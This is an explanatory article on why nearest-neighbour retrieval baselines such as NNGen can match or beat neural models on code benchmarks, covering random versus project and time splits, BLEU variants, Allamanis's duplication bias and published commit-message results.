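# Why nearest-neighbour retrieval can rival neural models on code benchmarks when test data overlap training projects

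## Code benchmarks, data splits and the nearest-neighbour baseline

A code benchmark is a set of programming examples with known answers, which researchers use to compare programs that write or describe code. Most of the examples come from public projects on the hosting site GitHub. Each project, or repository, holds the files and history of one piece of software. Since about 2016, researchers have mostly built neural models, which are networks that learn numerical weights from training examples and use them to generate or select an answer.

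A nearest-neighbour baseline finds the training example most similar to the new input and outputs that example's answer unchanged. On several code benchmarks, this baseline has matched or beaten neural models. Much of its success comes from overlap, where test examples share a project, or nearly all their text, with training examples.

*Neural-machine-translation-based commit message generation* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2018) compared a nearest-neighbour baseline, NNGen, with the neural model from *Automatically Generating Commit Messages from Diffs using Neural Machine Translation* (Jiang, Armaly and McMillan, 2017). NNGen scored higher over the whole test set. In one example, a developer added a line to a build file so that FindBugs, a bug-finding tool, would check only the main source code, and described the change as "run Findbugs on main only". The neural model generated "Add ultimateandroiduicomponent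 project in demoofui", which has nothing to do with the change. NNGen found an older example in which someone had added the identical line, and copied its message, "Only run findbugs for main". The neural model had taken 38 hours to train on a GPU, while NNGen needed no training and processed the 3,000 test examples in about 30 seconds on a CPU.

That result may reflect the network or the test, depending on what the test examples have in common with the training examples and how researchers score the answers.

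### Four tasks

The FindBugs example comes from the task of commit message generation. When programmers save a change in Git, a version control system, they create a commit, which holds the change and a short message about it, such as "adds support for 9 inch tablet screen size". A diff is the text that records which lines the change removed and added. Jiang and colleagues treated the task as translation from the diff to the message.

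The benchmark built by Jiang and colleagues holds under 2% of the commits they started with, all of them small changes with short messages of one grammatical pattern. They began with about 2 million commits from the 1,000 most-starred Java projects on GitHub. They kept the first sentence of each message and dropped merges, rollbacks and very large diffs, which left 1.8 million commits. They then dropped commits with diffs longer than 100 tokens (words and punctuation marks) or messages longer than 30, which left 75,000, according to Liu and colleagues. A last filter kept only the 32,000 commits whose messages open with a verb and its object.

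Comment generation, also called code summarization, starts from a function instead of a code change. For a function that compares two numbers and returns the bigger one, a good comment would be "Returns the larger of two numbers".

In method naming, the input is the body of a function with its name hidden, and the output is a name such as `getLarger`. The name is only a few words long, but it has to describe what the code does.

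The remaining task is completing a test assertion. A unit test runs a small piece of code, and the assertion is the line that checks the outcome. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) give the example of a calculator in *Agent-Based Test Assertion Generation via Diverse Perspective Aggregation*. The method under test (the "focal method") runs when a user presses the clear-all button. The unfinished test creates a calculator and calls that method. One correct assertion is `assertEquals("0", calc.getScreen().getContent())`, which checks that the screen shows zero. To build a benchmark for this task, Watson, Tufano and colleagues (2020), in *On Learning Meaningful Assert Statements for Unit Test Cases*, took tests that developers had written, replaced each assertion with a placeholder for the program to fill in, and appended the focal method's code.

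### Three ways to divide the examples

Researchers divide a benchmark into training, validation and test sets. A neural model learns its weights from the training set. Researchers use the validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and they keep the test set apart to measure the finished model's performance. Watson and colleagues, for example, divided 188,154 test-and-assertion pairs into 150,523 for training, 18,816 for validation and 18,815 for testing.

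These sizes reveal nothing about which examples went where. Suppose a tiny benchmark draws three commits from each of three invented projects:

- Kettle: January 2019, June 2019, March 2020
- Lantern: March 2019, November 2019, August 2020
- Harbour: May 2019, February 2020, October 2020

Here are three ways to put three commits in each part.

| Split | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
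| Random | Kettle Jan 2019, Lantern Aug 2020, Harbour Feb 2020 | Kettle Mar 2020, Lantern Mar 2019, Harbour Oct 2020 | Kettle Jun 2019, Lantern Nov 2019, Harbour May 2019 |
| By project | All of Kettle | All of Lantern | All of Harbour |
| By time | Kettle Jan 2019, Lantern Mar 2019, Harbour May 2019 | Kettle Jun 2019, Lantern Nov 2019, Harbour Feb 2020 | Kettle Mar 2020, Lantern Aug 2020, Harbour Oct 2020 |

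A random split assigns examples by chance, so one project can appear in both the training and test sets. For every test commit in the toy benchmark, the training set contains another commit from the same project. Some of these training commits are later than the test commits. For example, the Lantern commit in the test set dates from November 2019, and the one in the training set dates from nine months later.

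A split by project puts all examples from a project on the same side. Harbour is in the test set, so the model sees none of its examples in training. The split does not depend on dates, so the training set includes the Kettle commit of March 2020 even though one of the Harbour test commits is ten months older.

In a split by time, all training examples are older than all test examples, but the same project may appear on both sides. A program tested on Lantern's August 2020 commit can use Lantern's earlier commits but not its later ones. Each split represents a different use of the finished tool, such as starting on an unfamiliar project or continuing with a known one.

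Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization*, name three ways to split data: at random (mixed-project), by project (cross-project) and by time (time-segmented). They surveyed 18 papers that introduced models for comment generation or method naming. Fifteen used a random split, four split by project (one did both), and none split by time.

Popular benchmarks also differ in whether they split data by project. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes three collections of Java methods with comments. TL-CodeSum has 87,136 pairs from 9,732 projects, shuffled before splitting, so methods from one project can appear in both the training and test sets. CodeSearchNet, with 496,688 methods, and Funcom, with 2.1 million, keep all methods from a project in the same set. A model can therefore score well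 on TL-CodeSum but do badly on projects absent from its training data.

### How a nearest-neighbour baseline works

The procedure needs a retrieval pool, the set of training examples the baseline may copy from.

1. Count how often each word occurs in the new input, and do the same for every input in the pool. Each input becomes a list of numbers, or vector, with one position per word in the vocabulary.
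2. Compute the similarity between the new vector and every vector in the pool.
3. Take the pool example with the highest similarity.
4. Output its answer, unchanged.

A common choice for step 2 is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors a and b with n positions it is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

Word counts are never negative, so the result lies between 0 (no words in common) and 1 (the same words in the same proportions). Dividing by the lengths of the vectors prevents a long input from scoring higher merely because it contains many words.

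Take a new diff that adds the two lines `import json` and `import sys`, and a pool of two older diffs. Counting only words gives this:

| | import | json | sys | os | return | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New diff | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ? |
| Older diff A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | "Add missing imports" |
| Older diff B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | "Return data as json" |

For A, the numerator is 2×2 + 1×1 = 5, and both vectors have length √6, so the cosine is 5/6, or 0.83. For B, the numerator is 1 and the lengths are √6 and √2, so the cosine is 0.29. A is closer, so the baseline outputs "Add missing imports".

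Because word counts discard word order, Liu and colleagues designed NNGen to use cosine similarity only to find the five closest diffs, then pick one with a slower measure that is sensitive to order. Other baselines also copy the output of a similar training example but measure similarity differently. For comments, Gros, Sezhiyan and colleagues (2020), in *Code to Comment "Translation"*, loaded the training functions into an off-the-shelf search engine with default settings, queried it with each test function and returned the comment of the top hit. For assertions, *Revisiting and Improving Retrieval-Augmented Deep Assertion Generation* (2023) describes a method by Yu and colleagues that returns the assertion of the most similar training test, judged by Jaccard similarity, another measure of shared words.

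None of these programs analyses what the code does, and it's easy to construct inputs on which they fail. Gros and colleagues point out that replacing `+` with `*` and a 0 with a 1 can turn a function that computes a sum into one that computes a factorial. The two versions share almost every token, but a baseline that retrieves one for the other will copy an incorrect comment.

### How BLEU scores an answer

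Exact agreement is a lot to ask of a sentence, so most work on commit messages and comments uses BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many short word sequences a generated text shares with a reference text. The reference here is what the developer wrote. A sequence of n consecutive words is an n-gram, and for each n from 1 to 4 the n-gram precision is

pₙ = (n-grams of the generated text that also occur in the reference) / (all n-grams of the generated text)

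Each n-gram in the reference can count only once, so repeating a correct word earns nothing extra. The score combines the four precisions in a geometric mean:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is the brevity penalty. Without it, a program could get high precision by generating only the one or two words most likely to match the reference. If the generated text has c words and the reference has r, then BP is 1 when c is greater than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. Authors usually multiply the final score by 100.

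In the FindBugs example, the reference message is "run Findbugs on main only" and NNGen's copied message is "Only run findbugs for main". Both have five words, so BP is 1. If case is ignored, four of the five words match, as does one of the four word pairs ("run findbugs"), but no three-word or four-word sequence matches. The precisions are 4/5, 1/4, 0 and 0, so their product and the score are zero. The neural model's irrelevant message also scores zero.

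Most people would call the copied message correct, and the usual repair is smoothing, which means adjusting the precisions so that one zero does not wipe out everything else. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Commit Message Generation Models*, compared three variants of BLEU that earlier papers had used, often without drawing attention to the difference:

- B-Moses uses no smoothing and treats "Fix" and "fix" as different words.
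- B-Norm converts both texts to lower case and adds one to the numerator and denominator of pₙ for every n above 1.
- B-CC keeps capitals distinct and smooths by averaging. It replaces the number of matches at each n with the mean of the values at n − 1, n and n + 1.

Under B-Norm, the copied FindBugs message has n-gram precisions of 4/5, 2/5, 1/4 and 1/3, for a score of 40.4. The neural message shares no word with the reference and still scores zero. B-Norm therefore puts the copied message well ahead, although B-Moses ties the two. Capitalisation alone can greatly change a short message's score. In an example from Tao and colleagues, the reference is "Fix merge conflicts" and the generated text is "fix merge conflicts". B-Moses gives 0, B-CC gives 25 and B-Norm gives 100. More than 17% of the messages in their dataset are this short, with fewer than five tokens.

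Authors also differ in how they combine results over a test set. Liu and colleagues, following Jiang and colleagues, pooled the n-gram counts of all test messages and computed the four precisions once. With pooling, a single message without a four-word match lowers the score only slightly. But long messages carry more weight because they contain more n-grams, and a three-word message contributes nothing to p₄ even when it matches the reference exactly. The alternative is to score each message separately and average the scores, which gives every message equal weight.

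The choice of BLEU variant can change the ranking when one system is better at short messages, or gets the words right but not the capitals, and another is better at reproducing long phrases. Tao and colleagues compared systems on the dataset of Jiang and colleagues. Jiang's neural model scored lower than the later PtrGNCMsg under B-Moses (34.0 to 35.4) but higher under B-Norm (31.1 to 29.9). On a different dataset, switching from B-Moses to B-Norm moved first place from NNGen to a neural model.

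It is not fully settled which BLEU variant deserves more trust. Tao and colleagues had three raters judge 100 generated messages on which the variants disagreed strongly. B-Norm had the highest rank correlation with the ratings (0.62, against 0.54 for B-CC and 0.20 for B-Moses), which they credited to smoothing and lowercasing. Dey, Vinayakarao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Commit Message Generation*, reused the same rated messages and agreed about lowercasing, but found that smoothing slightly reduced the correlation, from 0.705 for plain BLEU to 0.691 or 0.681. Their correlation for plain BLEU is so much higher than Tao and colleagues' for B-Moses that the two implementations probably differ. With only 100 messages, all picked because the variants disagreed on them, the evidence looks solid for lowercasing but not for smoothing.

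Comment generation has the same problem with its own BLEU variants. Shi and colleagues compared six, and their raters favoured BLEU-DC, which smooths only the precisions that are zero. They also found published comparisons that mixed scores from different variants, and software that could return a BLEU above 700%. Tokenization also affects the score. In a toy example from Gros and colleagues, the reference contains "calls function foo()" and the output "uses function foo()". Treating the brackets as separate tokens, instead of splitting only at spaces, raises the BLEU-DC score by nearly 40 points. BLEU scores from two papers are comparable only if both use the same variant and tokenization.

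### Exact match and F1

Exact match is the share of test examples where the output is identical to the reference. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of output words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of reference words that are in the output).

Researchers use F1 mainly for method names, after splitting each name into words. If the true name is `getLargestValue` and the output is `getLargest`, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8.

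Exact match is a common measure for assertions, but it can be too strict. The calculator test could also use `assertTrue` to check that the screen content equals "0", and exact match would count that as a failure. When Watson and colleagues read 100 outputs that did not match the developer's assertion, they judged about a tenth to be acceptable alternatives. A nearest-neighbour baseline can score an exact match only if the developer's answer already appears word for word in the retrieval pool.

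## How overlap raises the score of a method that copies

A benchmark score is usually an average over test examples, so a file that appears three times in the test set counts three times. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) splits this average into one part for distinct examples and another for repeats.

Let D be a dataset with |D| examples, and let f(x) be a program's score on example x. The measured score f̂ is the mean over all of D:

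f̂ = (1/|D|) × Σ f(xᵢ)

Now let X be the list of distinct examples, with |X| entries, and let cᵢ be the number of times that xᵢ occurs in D. The counts add up to |D|, so the same mean can run over X instead:

f̂ = (1/|D|) × Σ cᵢ f(xᵢ)

Writing cᵢ as 1 + (cᵢ − 1) separates the first copy of each example from its surplus copies:

f̂ = (1/|D|) × [Σ f(xᵢ) + Σ (cᵢ − 1) f(xᵢ)]

Allamanis gives names to the pieces:

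- The duplication factor d = (|D| − |X|) / |D| is the share of D that consists of surplus copies.
- The unbiased score f̄ = (1/|X|) × Σ f(xᵢ) is the mean when each distinct example counts once.
- The duplication bias β = (1/(|D| − |X|)) × Σ (cᵢ − 1) f(xᵢ) is the mean score on the surplus copies.

The first sum in the brackets is |X| f̄ and the second is (|D| − |X|) β. Dividing both by |D| gives

f̂ = (1 − d) f̄ + d β

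or, in words, measured score = (1 − d) × unbiased score + d × duplication bias.

Suppose a test set has ten files, three of which are copies of one another. A program scores 90 on the repeated file and 40 on each of the other seven. Two of the ten files are surplus copies, so d is 0.2, and both score 90, so β is 90. The unbiased score f̄, taken over the eight distinct files, is (90 + 7 × 40)/8 = 46.25. The measured score is 0.8 × 46.25 + 0.2 × 90 = 55, almost nine points higher. Despite its name, β is a score, not a difference. Duplicates raise the measured score only when β exceeds f̄, so repeats of an unusually hard file would lower it.

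The formula describes repeats within a single set. When a test example has an identical or nearly identical copy in the training set, the duplicate affects the result through f instead. The program scores higher on that example because the answer is already in its training data. Allamanis makes this point in the text, outside the formula. The effect is largest for a nearest-neighbour baseline, so overlap can inflate the baseline's score even when no two test examples are alike and d is zero.

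Random splits easily produce such pairs. If 80% of examples go to training, a test example's only duplicate has about an 80% chance of being among them. With two duplicates, the chance that at least one is in training rises to 96%. Allamanis suggests deleting duplicates or weighting each copy by 1/cᵢ, where cᵢ is the number of copies. Weighting keeps duplicated examples from counting extra in the average score, but it leaves the copies in the retrieval pool, where the baseline can still find them.

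### When the baseline overtakes a neural model

Overlap also helps neural models, which can memorise training examples, so a high score for the retrieval baseline does not by itself explain a change in ranking. Explaining the change requires comparing the baseline and a neural model on test examples that overlap the training projects and on those that do not.

Let p be the share of test examples that overlap with the training set. This p differs from d, because it counts test examples with a match in training and ignores repeats within the test set. The baseline scores C_o on the overlapping examples and C_n on the rest, and the neural model scores N_o and N_n. Their overall scores are

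baseline = p C_o + (1 − p) C_n

neural model = p N_o + (1 − p) N_n

Setting the two equal and collecting terms gives p (C_o − N_o) = (1 − p)(N_n − C_n). The left side is the baseline's advantage on overlapping examples, weighted by how common they are. The right side is the neural model's advantage on the others. Solving for p gives the tie point:

p* = (N_n − C_n) / [(N_n − C_n) + (C_o − N_o)]

This assumes that the baseline is better on overlapping examples and the neural model is better on the rest. If one system is better on both, it scores higher at every p.

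In an invented example, the baseline scores 80 on overlapping examples and 5 on the rest, while the neural model scores 70 and 10. Their overall scores are equal when 5/(5 + 10), or one third, of the test examples overlap.

| Share of overlapping examples | Baseline | Neural model | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 22 | Neural model |
| 1/3 | 30 | 30 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 42.5 | 40 | Baseline |

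The neural model scores twice as high as the baseline on new examples in every row, but a researcher who saw only the overall scores at p = 0.5 would rank it second. It would also seem much stronger than at p = 0.2, because its score rises from 22 to 40 without any change in the model. The overlap needed to reverse the ranking depends on the gap between the two methods on new examples and the gap on overlapping ones. If the neural model scored 25 on new examples instead of 10, the tie point would rise to two thirds.

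Allamanis recommends including a nearest-neighbour baseline in evaluations, partly because a baseline that does "too well" against widely used models can be a sign that the data contain duplicates.

The arithmetic is exact for any score that averages over examples, such as exact match. For BLEU with pooled counts, the weighted average is only an approximation. An experiment on translating European Union law shows how far off it can be. Zhang, Utiyama and colleagues (2018), in *Guiding Neural Machine Translation with Retrieved Translation Pieces*, took a neural translation model and added a bonus for phrases from the translations of similar training sentences. They then divided the test sentences into two halves by similarity to the closest training sentence. These are the BLEU scores from English to German, with the plain mean of the two halves added:

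| | Similar half | Dissimilar half | Mean of halves | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural model | 60.93 | 32.25 | 46.59 | 43.76 |
| With retrieved phrases | 73.26 | 34.28 | 53.77 | 50.15 |

The whole-set scores are about three points below the means, which would happen if the dissimilar half contained more text. But the approximation still reproduces the main pattern. Retrieval added 12 points on the similar half and 2 on the dissimilar half. The combined system still generates its own translation, so unlike a pure retrieval baseline, it did not score below the model without retrieval on unfamiliar sentences.

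On a news translation benchmark, the same method gave no significant improvement. Zhang, Utiyama and colleagues measured the similarity of two sentences as one minus the ratio of word edits to the length of the longer sentence. About 29% of the legal test sentences had a similarity of at least 0.8 to a training sentence, compared with less than 1% of the news sentences.

### Rare words

A neural model can do worse than the baseline on test examples that overlap the training data, even though it trains on the same examples the baseline copies from. The usual explanation is that neural models tend to output frequent words.

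*Retrieval-based Neural Source Code Summarization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a Python function that creates an application on IIS, a Microsoft web server. The developer's comment is "create an iis application". A neural model generated "create the new app". The two most similar training functions, one by syntax and one by the network's representation of the code, had the comments "remove an iis application" and "create an iis virtual directory". Both contain the rare word "iis", which the neural model missed.

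The bias toward common words comes from how these networks are trained. Training adjusts the weights to make each correct next word more probable, and the training objective sums the results over every word in every comment. A common word such as "create" enters that sum far more often than "iis", so predicting it well improves the objective more. At test time the network generates one word at a time, and where it is uncertain, a common word is often more likely to be correct. The baseline copies a whole comment, including any rare names in it.

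A copied comment can get a high BLEU score even when it is wrong. Suppose the reference is "create an iis application", the copied comment is "remove an iis application", and the neural model produces "create the new app". The neural model has the right verb, while the copied comment describes the opposite operation. Counting the final full stop as a token, the copied comment matches the reference on four of five tokens, three of four pairs, two of three triples and one of two four-token sequences. Its unsmoothed BLEU is 66.9, and the neural model's is zero. With the smoothing in B-Norm, the scores are 75 and 29.

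Rare words appear in enough comments to affect overall benchmark scores. Of the 108,726 Python comments that Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied, 81% contain at least one word that occurs no more than 100 times in the collection, and 43% contain one that occurs no more than ten times. They built a hybrid that mixes the network's word probabilities with probabilities from the two retrieved functions, weighted by similarity. Among words that occur only once in the training set, the hybrid got 1.77 times as many right as the network alone on Python and 1.93 times as many on Java. The ratio fell as the words became more frequent. This fits the explanation well, although the test compares the network with a hybrid, not pure copying.

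Some older networks could not produce a rare name because they chose whole words from a fixed vocabulary. Zhang, Wang and colleagues capped theirs at 50,000 words and replaced everything else with a placeholder. Later networks assemble words from smaller pieces and can in principle spell any name. They still have to learn when to use it, and *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) points out that many functions in custom libraries appear only a few times. The same problem can affect the pieces. *From Where Words Come* (2026) examined three code models from 2024 for vocabulary entries that training had barely adjusted, and judged it highly probable that some of them came from single repositories.

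The evidence from ordinary language is more mixed. *Incorporating Discrete Translation Lexicons into Neural Machine Translation* (Arthur, Neubig and Nakamura, 2016) found that neural translation often gets infrequent content words wrong, and that adding a dictionary raised scores by about two BLEU points. But *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared German–English systems of similar quality and found that neural translation handled very infrequent words better than older statistical translation did. Neural models may therefore struggle with rare words and still be no worse at them than some alternatives.

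Retrieval does not always help with rare words. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) examines a system that looks up similar contexts before predicting each word and mixes the words that followed them into the model's prediction. On Wikipedia text, the lookup improved predictions of frequent words but worsened predictions of rare ones, because most of the rare target words were missing from the retrieved neighbours. The original test set shared much of its wording with the training data, so Nishida and colleagues built another with more rare word sequences. Retrieval cut perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 14.37 to 10.74 on the original test set but only from 17.30 to 15.68 on the new one.

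Copying therefore beats a neural model on a rare name only if the nearest example contains that name. This condition is easy to meet on code benchmarks because of the way developers name things within a project. The baseline's advantage, C_o − N_o, shrinks if the network is large enough to memorise the overlapping examples.

### Why the closest example often comes from the same project

Developers can name a variable or function almost anything, a freedom that *Big Code != Big Vocabulary* (2020) contrasts with natural language, but they tend to reuse the names nearby. Hellendoorn and Devanbu (2017), in *Are Deep Neural Networks the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code?*, note that a local variable may appear repeatedly in one Java method and nowhere else. Packages, the folders that organise Java code, also have their own vocabularies. This local repetition is called the localness of software.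 Tu and colleagues had already used it in a cache, an extra set of word-sequence counts that covers only the current file. Hellendoorn and Devanbu extended the idea to the surrounding folders and the whole project.

In one illustration, a developer has typed `customer.` in a billing file. Based on code from other projects, the probability that `bill` comes next is only 0.1%, and generic names such as `get` are more likely. The probability of `bill` rises to 39% based on neighbouring packages and 99% based on the current file.

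Hellendoorn and Devanbu also measured the effect on real Java projects. Their models predicted each token in a file with the rest of the project available, and were scored in bits per token, where lower is better. A model that treated all the code it had seen alike scored 5.30 bits. Adding a cache for the current file reduced this to 3.32. Giving priority to nearby folders instead reduced it to 2.94, and doing both reduced it to 2.23. Neighbouring files were thus about as informative as the file itself, and a random split helps the baseline by leaving those files in the retrieval pool.

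When test and training files share a project, a method that copies has more similar text to draw on, and that text predicts the next token better than equally similar text from other projects. In *Capturing Structural Locality in Non-parametric Language Models*, Xu, He and colleagues (2021) retrieved the most similar contexts from other files for each position in a Java file and checked whether the same token came next. Contexts from the same project, and especially from the same folder, were closer on average. The same token also followed them far more often than it followed contexts from other projects at the same small distance.

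Similarity measures depend heavily on names. When *CLARC* (2026) replaced the identifiers in C and C++ code with neutral or random ones, neural code search models performed much worse. Word-count methods such as the baseline rely on shared words by design, and projects have many words in common.

Some same-project neighbours share much more than names. LeClair and McMillan (2019), in *Recommendations for Datasets for Source Code Summarization*, single out overloaded methods, which have the same name but take different kinds of input. A Java class might have one `getLarger` for whole numbers and another for decimals, with almost identical code and the same comment, "Returns the larger of two numbers". If a random split puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, the baseline gets a perfect score on the test method by copying the comment from the training one.

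Code generators add more near-duplicates. Allamanis had already removed duplicates across projects from one C# collection, and most of those that remained were within projects. Many were automatically generated files. LeClair and McMillan warn that generated code can also be very similar from one project to another, so splitting the data by project does not necessarily remove this overlap.

Commit messages also overlap because teams reuse their own wording. Suppose the developers of Kettle, an invented project, write "Bump version to 2.3" at one release and "Bump version to 2.4" at the next. The two diffs probably change the same line of the same file, so a retrieval method can easily match the new diff to the old one. Copying the old message gets three of the four words right, including the team's preference for "bump" over "update" or "increase", which the code change alone would not reveal.

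### What Cover and Hart's theorem promises

There is a classic result in favour of copying the nearest answer. In 1967 Cover and Hart proved an upper limit on how often it goes wrong when there are two possible answers, or classes. Let R* be the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any method could achieve on the problem. As the number of training examples grows without limit, the error rate R of the nearest-neighbour rule satisfies

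R* ≤ R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

If the best possible method is wrong 10% of the time, copying the nearest example's answer is wrong at most 18% of the time in the limit, as the training data grow without bound. If perfect prediction is possible, the error rate of copying goes to zero.

With enough examples, the nearest neighbour of an input x is so close to x that the two have nearly the same class probabilities. Let r be the probability of the less likely of the two classes at that point. The best method always picks the likelier class, so it is wrong with probability r. Copying the neighbour's class is wrong when x has the likelier class and its neighbour the less likely one, or the other way round, which happens with probability 2r(1 − r). Averaging r over all inputs gives R*, the best method's average error rate. Because the mean of r² is at least the square of the mean of r, the average error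 rate of copying is at most 2R*(1 − R*).

*On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) restates Cover and Hart's theorem, which requires training and test examples to be independent draws from one distribution. Cover and Hart also needed some conditions on that distribution, but Devroye showed that these were unnecessary. The draws must still be independent and come from the same distribution, because this guarantees a close neighbour.

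A random split approximates drawing training and test examples from a single source, because both come from the same pool of projects. An unseen project breaks this assumption. Its internal names and commit message conventions may be absent from every training project, in which case even unlimited examples from the old projects need not bring the nearest neighbour any closer. *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2014) states Cover and Hart's original conditions in terms of the distribution's support, roughly the region where examples can occur, and code from a new project can fall outside it. Cover and Hart's theorem also assumes an unlimited training set, so it gives no error limit for a benchmark of 26,000 commits.

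The theorem is also hard to apply to comments and commit messages, because it counts each answer as right or wrong. Every possible sentence would have to be its own class, and with very many classes the upper limit approaches R*(2 − R*). Two developers rarely describe a change in identical words, so even an ideal program would usually miss the exact sentence. If it missed 95% of the time, the upper limit for the nearest-neighbour rule would be 99.75%. The theorem also does not apply to BLEU, which gives partial credit.

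## Retrieval against neural models on published benchmarks

Most of the published results that favour copying date from 2017 to 2023. Their neural models are small by later standards, and researchers usually trained them from scratch on the benchmark's own training set. The results are too old to show which method works better today, but they are still the main evidence on what a nearest-neighbour baseline can reveal about a benchmark.

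### Commit messages: NNGen against a translation model

Liu and colleagues wanted to know why the neural model of Jiang and colleagues did so well. Jiang and colleagues had randomly split 32,208 commits into about 26,000 for training and 3,000 each for validation and testing. The commits came from at most 1,000 projects, an average of at least 32 commits per project, so most test commits probably came from projects that also had commits in the training set.

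Two raters compared 200 messages the model generated for test commits with the developers' messages, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 7 (identical in meaning). They gave 71 messages a 6 or a 7. Liu and colleagues then searched the training set for keywords from those 71 messages, and for 70 of them found a nearly identical message attached to a similar diff. For example, one test commit added `import h2o_hosts` to a Python test file, and the model generated "Add h2o_hosts". A training commit had added the same module to another test file, with the message "add h2o_hosts".

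So the model hardly ever wrote a good message without a close precedent. Liu and colleagues did not establish whether a close precedent usually led to a good message, because they searched only for matches to the good ones.

NNGen builds on this finding. It takes the five diffs with the highest cosine similarity to the new diff, computes BLEU between the new diff and each of them as if the diffs were sentences, and copies the commit message of the highest-scoring one.

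| Dataset | Neural model | NNGen | NNGen's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.92 | 38.55 | 6.63 |
| Cleaned | 14.19 | 16.42 | 2.23 |

To make the cleaned dataset, Liu and colleagues deleted commits from the training, validation and test sets when they thought the messages could be written without a learned model. A bot in the Liferay project had produced 12.8% of the test messages, all of them "ignore update" followed by a file name. Another 3.2% were stock phrases such as "update changelog" or "bump version". Liu and colleagues then retrained the neural model on the remaining commits.

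The neural model lost 56% of its score and NNGen lost 57%. Part of the loss could have come from having 16% less training data, as Liu and colleagues acknowledged. Tao and colleagues later ruled this out. They tested Jiang's model, as trained on the original data, and its B-Norm score was 94.43 on the bot and stock messages and 19.09 on the rest. Retraining on the cleaned data raised the score on the rest to 21.60, so the smaller training set did no harm. The scores fell because the original benchmark contained many easy messages, on which both methods did well.

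After cleaning, which did not remove near-duplicates, NNGen's lead fell from 21% to 16%. Liu and colleagues suspected that NNGen did well because most test commits have a very similar training commit. To check, they computed the cosine similarity between each test diff and its closest training diff. Most values were above 0.7, and the pattern was the same when they reshuffled the whole dataset and repeated the measurement on ten different test portions.

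This makes overlap a likely cause of NNGen's lead but does not isolate its effect. Liu and colleagues did not score the two systems separately on test commits with and without a close match, or report how often NNGen copied from the same project. High cosine similarity between diffs also does not guarantee a usable message. When a developer changed a version number to release HikariCP, a Java library, NNGen retrieved the message "prepare for next development iteration", which describes a different stage of the release process.

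NNGen is faster than the neural model mostly because it needs no training. Liu and colleagues report that it is more than 2,600 times as fast, a figure that includes the neural model's training time. After training, the neural model took between 4.5 and 17 minutes to process a test set, depending on the dataset and graphics card, while NNGen took about half a minute. NNGen compares each new diff with every training diff, so it takes longer as the retrieval pool grows.

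### What human raters thought

Six PhD students rated the two systems' messages for 200 commits from the cleaned dataset, with three students per commit. They scored each message from 0 (no similarity to the developer's message) to 4 (identical in meaning) without knowing which system had produced it.

| | Neural model | NNGen |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 1.34 | 1.46 |
| Rated 3 or 4 | 27.4% | 27.8% |
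| Rated 2 | 8.8% | 14.3% |
| Rated 0 or 1 | 63.8% | 57.9% |

Liu and colleagues report that the difference is significant (p = 0.01). This p-value may be too low, because the test appears to use all 600 pairs of ratings even though each commit supplied three of them. The difference is also small. The two systems produced good messages about equally often, and NNGen's advantage came from producing mediocre messages where the neural model produced bad ones. More than half of the messages from both systems were bad.

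The neural model had the higher average rating on 30 commits. On 20 of these, both messages were poor, but the neural model's was rated higher because it started with the right verb. On nine of the other ten, its message was identical to a training message apart from capitalization. In effect, the neural model had retrieved a better neighbour than NNGen. For example, one developer added a SuperFinalize rule to a style checker's settings. The neural model produced "Added DefaultComesLast checkstyle rule", which has the wrong rule but the right kind of change, while NNGen copied a message about removing a rule.

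The neural model generated a new message in only one of the ten cases, "Prepare release HikariCP-1.3.9". The training set contained messages of the same form with other version numbers, and the generated number was wrong because the developer had released version 1.3.8. Liu and colleagues concluded that the network could generalise, but only to a very limited extent.

Neither system came close to the highest score the task allows. Liu and colleagues found that 180 of the 3,000 test commits had messages containing a word that appears in no training example and no test diff. A system that reproduced every other message perfectly, and did no better than the neural model on those 180, would have a BLEU of 92.94. NNGen scored 38.55, which was enough to beat a weak neural model on a test that favoured copying.

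### The same baseline on other commit data

Tao and colleagues ran NNGen and four neural models on several datasets and scored them with all three BLEU variants described earlier. One dataset came with CoDiSum, a 2019 neural model that represents the structure of the changed code as well as its text. The dataset's creators had removed duplicates, and Tao and colleagues describe its training and test sets as not overlapping.

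| Dataset | BLEU variant | NNGen | Best neural model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang, original | B-Moses | 38.54 | 35.41 (PtrGNCMsg) |
| | B-Norm | 34.74 | 31.11 (Jiang's model) |
| | B-CC | 29.44 | 26.00 (Jiang's model) |
| Jiang, cleaned | B-Moses | 16.41 | 15.08 (Jiang's model) |
| | B-Norm | 23.07 | 21.60 (Jiang's model) |
| | B-CC | 16.77 | 15.48 (Jiang's model) |
| CoDiSum, deduplicated | B-Moses | 3.04 | 1.74 (CoDiSum) |
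| | B-Norm | 9.07 | 15.45 (CoDiSum) |
| | B-CC | 5.27 | 5.72 (CoDiSum) |

NNGen leads under every BLEU variant on both versions of Jiang's data. On the deduplicated data it leads only under B-Moses, where all scores are so low that a few matching phrases determine the ranking. It ranks last of the five systems there under B-Norm, the variant that agreed best with Tao and colleagues' raters.

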